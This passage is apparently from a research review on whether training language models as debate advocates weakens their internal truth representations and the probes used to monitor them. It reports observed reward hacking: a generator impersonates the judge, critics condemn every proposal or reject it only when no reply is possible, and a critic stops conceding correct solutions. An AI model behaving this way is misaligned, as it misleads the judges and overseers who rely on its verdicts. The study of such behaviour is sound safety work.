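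Knowing what is true can help an advocate even when the reward doesn't explicitly include truth, because it helps the advocate spot flaws in an opponent's case and avoid false claims that the judge can check.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, build on Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics in which an informed sender decides what to reveal to a receiver who understands the sender's motives. In their tasks, the sender's reward depends only on what the receiver does. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and the receiver endorses it only if it seems at least 50% likely. A sender whose messages don't depend on the truth gives the receiver no information and never wins an endorsement. The sender does better by recommending the claim whenever it is true and in three out of seven cases when it is false. The sender then recommends it 60%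 of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of those recommendations are for true claims, which is just enough for the receiver to accept them all. Knowing the truth therefore raises the sender's success rate from 0 to 60%, even though the sender is rewarded equally for endorsements of true and false claims.

This argument applies only partly to debate. The sender gains by staying silent about some false claims and by committing in advance to a policy that the receiver knows. An assigned debater has to argue every time, so the receiver learns nothing from the fact that it is arguing. The debater can use its knowledge only to choose between arguments. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more persuasive, but in their formal setup the prompt includes the true state, and their claims come from collections of contested opinions. The sender therefore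 needs little factual knowledge of its own.

In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the reward for finding flaws also seems to have been weak. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, as after two rounds. When the judge read speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, accuracy was 75%, close to the 77% for real debates. The trained debaters wrote what looked like refutations, but there is little evidence that these affected the verdict.

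Even a strong incentive would protect a rather narrow kind of knowledge. The model infers from the text it is given whether a family in a story is travelling for money, and these debates don't require outside facts, such as whether Baghdad is in China. Truth directions fitted to one subject often transfer to others, so practice on stories might help maintain a shared direction, but that would need testing.

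### Drift without pressure

In pre-training, damage to a useful representation would make the model's predictions worse, so later updates would tend to repair it. If advocacy training doesn't use the representation, this repair doesn't happen. Small side effects could then accumulate, because each update changes weights that the truth direction shares with many other features.

The penalty for moving away from the reference copy only loosely protects the model's internal representation of truth. It limits how much the probabilities of speeches change on debate prompts, but it doesn't directly limit changes in activations. The model could stay fairly close to the reference copy on those prompts while its activations for plain factual statements changed. However, the model still needs most of its existing features to read a story and write a coherent speech, and if fine-tuning mainly reuses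 existing circuits, there may be little drift.

Drift seems most likely when the winning strategy doesn't depend on whether the assigned answer is true. This is more the case in consultancy than in debate, since repeating the same few quotations works much the same way for either answer. Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that an opponent discourages low-effort strategies, because an unsupported assertion looks worse beside a well-supported one.

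Drift and suppression should also look different as training continues. If each update moved the truth direction slightly and at random, a hundred times as many updates would move it only about ten times as far, while a steady push would move it up to a hundred times as far. Random drift should also move the control directions about as far as the truth direction.

### Arguing against one's own view

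Suppression requires that the model argue less convincingly when it represents its case as false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, a set of moral and other subjective questions five times each and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They kept only the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other on both sides. All four had higher Elo ratings, a measure of strength based on wins and losses, when they defended their own view.

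If this holds for factual questions, a model assigned a false answer starts at a disadvantage, and training could reduce that disadvantage by weakening the representation that causes it. But there are reasons to doubt that models argue better for what they believe. When different models debated the same question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with itself about 85% of the time on which side should win, so its own leanings probably decided many debates. The filter also kept only questions on which every model has a stable view. If the debaters and the judge tend to share these views, a model will win more often on its own side even if believing a position doesn't improve its arguments.

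A second test by Carro and colleagues suggests the opposite. They showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's own view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they usually offered more evidence. So these positions don't seem to have lost because the model couldn't argue for them. Carro and colleagues didn't train any models, so neither result shows how training would affect the gap.

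Any suppression would depend on whether the model itself represents an answer as false, and the model's view doesn't always match the answer key. When Arnesen and colleagues let the debater from the imitation stage choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one 66% of the time. If its choices reflect its view, random assignment makes it argue against that view half the time, but in about a third of those cases the assigned answer is correct. Sorting training examples by the answer key would therefore make any effect of insincere argument harder to detect. It would be better to sort them by the model's own choice or a probe's output, recorded before training.

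Even if there is a conflict, training could leave the model's representation of truth intact. The prompt states which answer to defend, so the model can learn to ignore its own assessment when it sees such an instruction. This only requires changing how later layers use that assessment during debates, and the assessment stays available for other tasks. I expect this to be the easier solution for a model that can already argue either side on request, but no one has shown that training produces it.

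### Both sides or only the false side

The mix of assignments could matter as much as the reward. Imagine a scale on which false answers start at 0 and true ones at 1, and suppose that defending an answer moves it up by 0.1 and attacking it moves it down by 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the effects combine:

| Assignments | False answer | True answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
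| Both sides of every question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the false side | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One random side: the false one | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One random side: the true one | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Arnesen and colleagues trained on both sides of every question, so in this simple picture the effects cancel. With one random side per question, the average gap stays at 1 but varies between questions, which would lower a probe's AUROC slightly. Only training that always assigns the false side shrinks the gap on every question. Because it trains the same behavior each time, its effect is also more likely to be general than confined to particular answers. In this respect it resembles training a model to speak for a character with false beliefs.

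The two effects cancel only if they are equal in size. If the model already defends true answers well, training on them may change it little, while training on false answers requires larger changes in the opposite direction. Balanced training would then still shrink the gap, only more slowly. Training one copy of the model on both sides, one on false sides only and one on true sides only would show whether this happens.

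Arnesen and colleagues' design also leaves no undefended falsehoods to compare with defended ones, because their model argues both for and against every false answer in the training set.

### When the model chooses its own answer

More recent experiments mostly let one player choose its answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The model uses the same weights as a generator, which writes a solution, and as a critic, which responds to it. A weaker judge with fixed weights votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

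The reward favors correct solutions because they are easier to defend. The generator's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% with the judge alone, and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the generator learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Even when Kenton and colleagues prompted the generator to give incorrect answers, debate training brought its accuracy to about the usual peak. An advocate with an assigned answer can't respond to the reward this way, because it can't switch to the correct answer.

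The critic's role is much closer to assigned advocacy. It always gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, and at 75% accuracy, about three in four of the solutions it attacks have the correct final answer. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. This is the clearest sign of suppression in any of these experiments, though it shows suppression only in what the model writes. The same weights were also being trained to solve the problems, which probably protects any representations the two roles share.

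In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic directly on the true labels, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. The experiment doesn't show whether a critic keeps this ability through debate training. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Knowing the right verdict evidently doesn't make it easy to persuade the judge, which weakens the case that the reward preserves truth information because that information is useful.

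A critic can also win without checking the solution. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, in a similar game on easier mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every proposal harshly. In the longer version of the game, it agreed that the proposal looked correct, then rejected it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a weak judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct proposals. These results come from a single training seed, but Kenton and colleagues saw critics dominate in much the same way until they limited the length of critiques.

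The text of a critic that condemns everything doesn't show whether the critic can still tell right answers from wrong ones. It isn't rewarded for making the distinction, so drift in its representation of truth is plausible here too. But bad behaviour under pressure from a judge isn't evidence of lost information. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding questions and kept the one that the judge liked best. This raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy, although selecting among outputs doesn't change the model's weights. Adding a critic removed the effect. Ten questions are too few for the effect sizes to mean much, but selection of this kind can make a model more persuasive and less accurate without changing any of its internal truth directions.

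Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring activations, but the studies by Arnesen and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues measured only behaviour: win rates, rewards, accuracy and the content of the speeches. The most informative activations to measure might be the critic's just before it starts to write. If a refitted probe could separate correct from incorrect solutions there as well as a probe did before training, the critic would have stopped conceding without losing the information that had led it to concede.

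## Whether fine-tuning reweights existing circuits, and what longer training changes

A critic that stops conceding but can still tell right solutions from wrong ones would fit a common finding about fine-tuning: a model's behaviour can change a lot while most of the machinery behind it stays in place. Researchers call a set of components that together perform a task a circuit. The components are attention heads, many of which work side by side in each attention step, and the small neural networks that follow each attention step, known as MLPs. If fine-tuning mostly makes existing circuits stronger or weaker, there is a simple argument that truth directions should survive advocacy training:

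1. Fine-tuning mostly reweights circuits that the model already has.
2. Truth directions come from pre-training and serve many tasks.
3. The reward for advocacy doesn't push against them.
4. So truth directions should survive advocacy training.

The argument gives fairly good reason to expect that a refitted probe would still work, but much less reason to expect the truth direction to stay the same. The argument does not depend on how long the training lasts.

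### Old abilities under a thin layer

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 provide much of the evidence that fine-tuning reweights existing circuits. The studies used models that are small and old by today's standards, so they show what fine-tuning can leave intact, but not what it does to current models.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew which abilities each model had. In their main experiment, a model learned to count how often the letters *a*, *b* and *c* occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting *a* and adding one.

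When b was rare in pre-training, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where this shortcut worked, and it got much worse at counting a's when asked to. But the old ability was still there. At the lower of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it, and a linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning adds a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an otherwise intact ability.

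Retraining the models to count a took 100 to 1,000 iterations when b was common in pre-training and about 3,000 when b was rare. A comparison model that had learned to count b, but not a, needed 4,500 iterations and the higher learning rate.

A test on small story-writing models gave a similar result. After one kind of training against plot twists, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a model that had seen no twists in pre-training. Thirty iterations of retraining raised the share to 56% in the model trained against twists and 31% in the other.

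The exception may matter more for truth probes than the general finding. Jain and colleagues' probe for the old count got worse when they used the higher learning rate, a tenth of the average pre-training rate, and the old ability was useful only as a shortcut. This is another reason to look for damage in the imitation stage of Arnesen and colleagues' debater, which used a much higher learning rate. Fast relearning is also weaker evidence than a working probe, because it shows that something useful remained but not that a linear probe could have read it.

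Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. An MLP contains thousands of pairs of key and value vectors. The better the incoming activation matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the MLP adds to the residual stream. Some of the values in GPT-2 promote swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weights before and after had cosine similarities above 0.99, and the toxic values hardly changed. The training had moved the activations away from the keys paired with these toxic values. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of those keys by ten, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458.

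DPO avoided the toxic keys by shifting the activations on prompts that used to produce toxic text. The shift was a fairly consistent vector, built up from tiny changes in many earlier layers, and it resembles an offset shift. If advocacy training taught a model to bypass its own assessment of an answer in the same way, a frozen truth probe might start to misclassify statements even though true and false ones were as far apart as before. This assumes that true and false statements shift by the same vector, which an experiment on toxic prompts can't show.

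Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Their prompts say which object is in each of seven boxes, then ask what one of the boxes contains. They found 72 attention heads that match the accuracy of the whole model on this task. One group of heads detects the position of the right object, another passes the position on, and a third uses it to fetch the object. They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

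| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, same 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | not fine-tuned | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

In the fine-tuned models, the original circuit accounts for 88 to 97% of the accuracy, while equally large random sets of heads account for close to 0%. But when Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found about 175 heads, roughly the original ones plus a hundred more with the same functions.

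They also copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the original Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The original model could use the new vectors without any adjustment, so fine-tuning must have kept their format roughly the same. But this doesn't show that the directions stayed fixed, because the layers that read those vectors act like a frozen probe, which can still work quite well after a rotation of 30 degrees.

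### New features and new mechanisms

More recent work on fine-tuning finds changes that are harder to describe as reweighting. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each. A feature whose direction has almost no length in the base model seems to be specific to the chat model.

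An earlier version of the method exaggerated how much was new. It penalised the length of every direction, which could shrink a feature to nothing in the base model even when the base model had it. This version labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed a direct check because they had traces in the base model. After Minder and colleagues changed the penalty, they found features that passed the check and were easy to interpret. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request, and one is active when the user states something false.

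These features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 features from the improved dictionary and added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the first few words of a reply, this closed half the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the less chat-specific half closed 6%.

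The feature for false statements is the most relevant here because it suggests that fine-tuning can give a model new ways to represent falsehood when the task requires them. A chat model has to detect when a user is wrong, and a model trained to argue assigned answers might similarly acquire a feature for weak points in its case. That feature could exist alongside the old truth direction or partly replace it. However, the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, so even these features could result from reweighting.

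Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method changes how a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned three base models of eight or nine billion parameters in three ways: on example replies, on replies preceded by written reasoning, and with ORPO, which learns from pairs of replies as DPO does but without a reference copy of the model. For each trained model, they computed a refusal direction, the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods.

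The directions from example replies and from ORPO were the most alike, but in the late layers of Gemma-2-9B their cosine fell from 0.8 to 0.72, which widened the angle between them from 37 to 44 degrees. Sampling noise probably explains some of this difference. Recomputing the directions from random subsets of prompts mostly gave cosines above 0.9, but gave only 0.7 to 0.8 in some earlier layers of the trained Qwen models.

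The components that drive refusal also differed between training methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after training on example replies, while the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect after training with written reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method rather than the data, but their comparison doesn't fully separate the two. ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and the written reasoning is itself additional data. Their result also concerns a behaviour that the training taught directly, whereas advocacy training doesn't teach a model which statements are true. By analogy, advocacy training is most likely to change the directions for what it does teach, such as which answer to defend and how confidently to defend it. The truth direction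 would be at risk mainly where it overlaps with these.

### Why the same circuit can write a new direction

Suppose fine-tuning really did nothing except strengthen and weaken existing components. The truth direction could still rotate, because it is a sum. Each component adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the difference between the average true and false activations is the sum of the differences that the components contribute:

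θ = a + b

Suppose the truth direction θ is the sum of two components' contributions, a and b, which are equal in length and at right angles. If fine-tuning triples b and leaves a unchanged, the angle between θ and a grows from 45 to about 72 degrees. The truth direction has rotated by about 27 degrees, although the model has no new components and each one still writes in its old direction.

This rotation does not harm a frozen probe. The component of θ along the old direction doubles, from 1.41 to 2.83 times the length of a, so the old probe separates true from false better if the spread of the activations stays the same. In real models, Tsatsos similarly found that instruction tuning rotated the direction for harmful requests by 17 to 34 degrees but changed the old probe's AUROC on the original benchmark by less than 0.03.

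Weakening one component can have the opposite effect. If fine-tuning removes b completely, θ rotates 45 degrees towards a and keeps only half of its original length along the old direction. Both cases count as reweighting. The truth direction keeps its angle only if the components that contribute to it change in the same proportion, and the studies of circuits give no reason to expect that.

The hundred extra heads that Prakash and colleagues found are another source of rotation. They help with the same job as the old heads but may write in somewhat different directions, which would rotate the direction even as the model does the job better.

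### Whether debates keep the direction in use

The premise about pre-training is plausible. Truth directions fitted to one subject often work on others, and Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model developed one because it helped with prediction. But a representation used for many tasks is safe only if the fine-tuning data includes enough of them, and a model debating short stories has little use for facts about cities and countries. Similarly, in the letter-counting experiments, accuracy on the old task fell most when the old ability was useful only as a shortcut.

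Mixing ordinary questions into the training is an easy way to help protect a model's truth direction. Ordinary instruction-following examples made up 40% of the data in Arnesen and colleagues' imitation stage, while the stage that rewarded winning used only debate speeches. The truth direction might therefore be better protected in the imitation stage, but that stage also had the higher learning rate, so it is hard to guess which stage would do more damage.

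A judge who reads only text can't reward a model for hiding information from a probe, but training can still change what the probe detects, because it changes any weight that affects the probability of a rewarded speech. Suppose that a strong signal in the middle layers that an answer is false makes a model hedge when it defends that answer, and the judge marks down hedging. Gradient descent, the procedure that computes each update, would then weaken both the signal and its link to the hedging at once, in proportion to how much each change increases the reward.

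The results on letter counting and toxicity suggest that models mostly change the link between their internal representations and their output. This supports the earlier guess that an advocate will learn to ignore its assessment of an answer rather than lose it. In the toxicity experiment, however, the bypass was a shift in the residual stream, which probes read, so a probe could register a change even if the model had lost no information.

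### What a KL penalty holds in place

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for departing from the starting model's outputs. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If R(y) is the reward for speech y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model does, training maximises

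average R(y) − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible speeches, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. DPO's formula includes the same penalty through β and the reference copy.

The penalty gives the training a definite end point. The formula is highest when π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β). If the reward is a judge's confidence, 0.8 in one speech and 0.6 in another, and β is 0.1, the odds of the first speech against the second grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After that, changing the model's outputs further cannot raise the formula's value, however long the training continues.

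In self-play, the end point of training can shift because the rewards change as the opponent's arguments change. A trainer can also replace the reference copy with the latest model after each round, which lets the model drift further from the original each time. Arnesen and colleagues kept such changes from accumulating by restarting their final training run from the imitation-stage model.

Lee and colleagues conjecture that the penalty explains why DPO made such small, widely spread changes in GPT-2, whereas ordinary fine-tuning, which usually has no such penalty, produced the localised wrappers in the letter-counting experiments. But the two experiments also differed in model, task and training algorithm, and neither compared training with and without the penalty. DPO also converged after only about 6,000 pairs, so the changes may have been small partly because the training was short. The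 penalty discourages a change to a weight only if that change would alter the outputs on the training prompts.

A truth direction can therefore move even on the debate prompts themselves, if the activations change and the outputs don't.

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures such changes by running the fine-tuned model's activations through both the original and the fine-tuned version of each layer. The original layer's output is the pre-training component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. The paper proves that if the fine-tuning components are small relative to the pre-training components throughout the network, the two models' final activations must be close.

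Nuti and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can significantly alter intermediate activations without visibly affecting next-token prediction. A penalty on outputs would miss such a change. Once a model's outputs have settled, small updates may therefore continue to move it between sets of weights that produce the same speeches but have different truth directions.

### Sparse updates

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning changes models less than other kinds of fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that it changes between 5 and 30% of the parameters and barely changes the rest. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared activations on the same prompts before and after training. Cosine similarity was 0.9998 or higher for models trained by reinforcement learning and between 0.79 and 0.96 for distilled models. He left the reinforcement-learning models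 out of his study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

That is encouraging for truth directions, but sparse updates can still damage them. In a model with eight billion parameters, 5% is 400 million, and a rank-one change to a matrix is enough to cancel its output along a single direction.

Even with a cosine of 0.9998, the truth direction could also have changed considerably. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 1.1 degrees, so each activation has moved sideways by about 2% of its length. The activations for true and false statements may differ by only a small fraction of that length. If the gap between their averages is 10% of an activation's length, and the two classes move by 2% in opposite directions at right angles to the gap, the truth direction turns by about 22 degrees. If both classes move by the same amount in the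 same direction, it doesn't turn. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the truth direction itself. A model trained on a judge's verdicts may also change more than the ones Tsatsos examined.

### Ten thousand small changes

The effect of longer training depends on whether successive updates move the truth direction the same way. In a simple calculation, the truth direction starts with a length of 1, and each update adds a change of length 0.001 at right angles to the original direction.

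If the changes point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. After 10,000 updates, that length is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, and the truth direction has turned by arctan(0.1), or about 6 degrees. If all the changes point the same way, the length is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the truth direction has turned by arctan(10), or about 84 degrees.

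Real training probably falls between these cases. In the middle column of the table, a tenth of each change points in a common direction and the rest is random. The first row uses the approximate number of updates in the stage where Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their debater for winning.

| Updates | All random | One tenth in common | All in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 470 | 1° | 3° | 25° |
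| 10,000 | 6° | 45° | 84° |
| 100,000 | 18° | 84° | 89° |

A tendency that is barely detectable in a short training run can dominate in a long one. If a study found a rotation of three degrees after 470 updates, the drift could stay harmless or reach 45 degrees after 10,000 updates.

How well a frozen probe works depends on the length of the gap between true and false as well as the angle it turns through. In this calculation, every change is at right angles to the original direction, so the gap lengthens as it turns and the original separation remains. The old probe therefore works as well as before, even after a turn of 84 degrees. If the gap instead kept its length, that turn would leave only a tenth of it along the old direction. In the earlier worked example, where the two classes start three standard deviations apart, the frozen probe's AUROC would then fall from 0.983 to about 0.58.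 A turn of six degrees would hardly change the AUROC.

The calculation also assumes that nothing pulls the direction back. Suppose that a model argues slightly better when its truth direction is in its original place, so that each update also undoes 0.1% of the existing displacement. The displacement then levels off at about 1 degree under random drift and 45 degrees under a steady push, however long the training lasts. Even a weak benefit of this kind could thus prevent most random drift, but a stronger one would be needed to counter a steady push.

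Advocacy training that assigns both sides of every question looks more like the random case, because the effects of training on each side should largely cancel.

But even a modest imbalance between the sides adds up. If 5,000 updates on false answers each push by 0.001 and 5,000 on true answers each push back by 0.0008, the net displacement is 1, which turns the direction by 45 degrees. An imbalance of this size is quite possible if the model already argues well for true answers.

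Some of what the model learns also doesn't depend on which side it is assigned. Every update may reward whatever the judge likes, such as confident assertion or more quotation. If the model represents confidence partly along the same direction as truth, these updates all push the same way, and assigning both sides doesn't cancel them. The result could be an offset shift if the push affects all statements equally, or a rotation if it affects true and false statements differently. No one has measured the size of either push, so where balanced advocacy falls between the table's columns is a guess.

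An experiment that takes fairly little compute could replace the guess with a measurement. A researcher could save the model at the start, middle and end of training, fit the truth direction each time, and compute the cosine between the direction's change in the first half and its change in the second. A cosine near 0 would indicate random drift, and one near 1 would indicate that training pushed the direction steadily one way. The researcher would need to fit the middle direction twice, on different statements, and use one fit for each half. If both halves shared a single fit, its error would add opposite changes to the two halves, which would make a steady push look random.

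## Truth directions before and after ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have already run simpler versions of this experiment on ordinary post-training, the supervised fine-tuning and preference training that turn a base model into a chat model. They usually compare the model only before and after this training. In general, a truth probe fitted to the base model works about as well on the chat model. The main exception is for lies told to please a user, which are closer to advocacy than statements about cities are.

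Around 2020, researchers probed BERT, an early Google language model, for grammatical features before and after fine-tuning. They generally found that most of the grammatical information survived and that the upper layers changed most. BERT is tiny by current standards and the probes didn't test for truth, so more recent work is a better guide.

### Carrying a truth probe from the base model to the chat model

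Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models fine-tuned from it, Meta's Instruct model and one that the Tülu 3 project made by supervised fine-tuning alone. They also compared the base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B.

They first mapped where each model draws on a fact when it labels a statement true or false. They used the pasting method that Marks and Tegmark had applied to Toronto and Chicago, on pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Every version drew on the fact at the city, the country and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for base Llama and its descendants correlated at 0.979 to 0.998. The correlations were just as high for the set built from facts in the Tülu fine-tuning data.

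Such correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before computing them, so a high correlation mostly means that the same few places matter in both models. The values at individual places still differed by up to half of the full scale. Two models could also store truth in the same place but along quite different directions.

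Copying activations between models gives a hint about how fine-tuning affects truth directions. When the researchers pasted activations from the base model into a fine-tuned one, the answer nearly always changed as expected. When they pasted from a fine-tuned model into the base model, it often didn't. The fine-tuned models could evidently still use the base model's format, but they had also begun to represent facts in a way that the base model's later layers couldn't use. That looks like a problem for frozen probes, which are also fitted to the base model and then applied to a fine-tuned model's activations.

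The truth probes survived anyway. Du and colleagues computed each model's truth direction by subtracting average activations, at layer 12 for Llama, and found high cosines between all three versions. They then used the direction as a probe, fitting it on five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth. The table gives its accuracy in percent, where "frozen" means the base model's probe:

| Test statements | Base model | Tülu, refitted | Tülu, frozen | Instruct, refitted | Instruct, frozen |
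| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The frozen probe beat the refitted one in 8 of these 12 comparisons and in 4 of 6 on Mistral, and no gap exceeded 5 percentage points. A frozen probe can do better here because the test statements were always on a subject that neither probe had seen. On average, the refitted probes were slightly more accurate on the fine-tuned models than the original probe was on the base model, so there is no sign of weakening. A large offset shift would have lowered the frozen probe's accuracy too, unless the researchers centred the activations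 separately for each model.

They also tested whether the direction still affects the models' answers, by adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model labelled statements. This moved its answers 66 to 90% of the way to complete confidence in the opposite label, compared with 62 to 88% for the Instruct model's own direction. So after post-training, the direction could still be read from the activations and still influenced the model's answers, at least when it had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". This doesn't show whether a model relies on the direction while writing an argument.

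The comparison leaves out a supervised version of Mistral, the one model in which something may have gone wrong. Du and colleagues tested it but dropped it from the truth experiments because it performed at chance. On negated Spanish translations, it assigned an average probability of 78% to "TRUE" even when the statement was false. The paper does not make clear whether the probes were at chance or only the model's answers. If only the answers were, fine-tuning may have disrupted how the model labels statements without changing its representation of truth. If the probes were too, ordinary fine-tuning may have weakened a truth direction.

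### The refusal direction did change

Truth directions look stable through post-training, but the refusal direction seems to change as chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. This suggests that the stability of truth directions isn't simply a result of post-training leaving every direction alone. Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Base Llama refused 21% of harmful requests, and the Instruct model refused 98%. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusal rate to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left the rate at 95%.

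The contrast is less clear than it looks from these figures. The researchers took each model's refusal direction from the layer and token where it worked best, which was the fourth-from-last token in base Llama and the last token in the Instruct model. Part of the difference may therefore come from reading at different places. In a small Qwen chat model, removing the base model's refusal direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% from removing the chat model's own direction. Still, it makes sense that post-training changed the refusal direction more than the truth direction, since it teaches models when to refuse and there is little reason for it to alter how they tell true from false.

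Refusal training also preserves much of the information that a model refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models tend to decline, such as the average rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They fitted probes to predict a base model's answers from its activations on a neutral sentence about the occupation, then applied the probes unchanged to the chat version. For many questions, the probes predicted the answers the chat model gave under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around refusals. The probes did worse on political figures and invented names.

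Many of these questions have no agreed true answer, so the probes detect what a model associates with an occupation rather than truth. The result is still a useful parallel, because refusal training changed how the models responded to questions about an occupation but often left the association detectable by a probe fitted before that training.

### Rotation at little cost

In Du and colleagues' experiments the truth direction hardly moved, so they don't show what happens to a frozen probe when the direction moves. Tsatsos provides some evidence on this. He trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them to the models' chat and distilled versions. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. He always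 tested a probe on kinds of request that were not in its training data.

| Base model (AUROC of its own probe) | Successor | Rotation | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 35° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 34° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
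| | Chat | 17° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 31° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Across the eight successors, the frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. The refitted probes all did better than the original had done on the base model, so fine-tuning had made safe and unsafe requests slightly easier to separate. The frozen probe missed part of this gain, and a researcher using it alone would have concluded that little had changed.

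The margins of error are wide enough that a modest loss can't be ruled out. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math, for example, the drop could plausibly be as large as 0.045. On requests from a second benchmark that was not in the probes' training data, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

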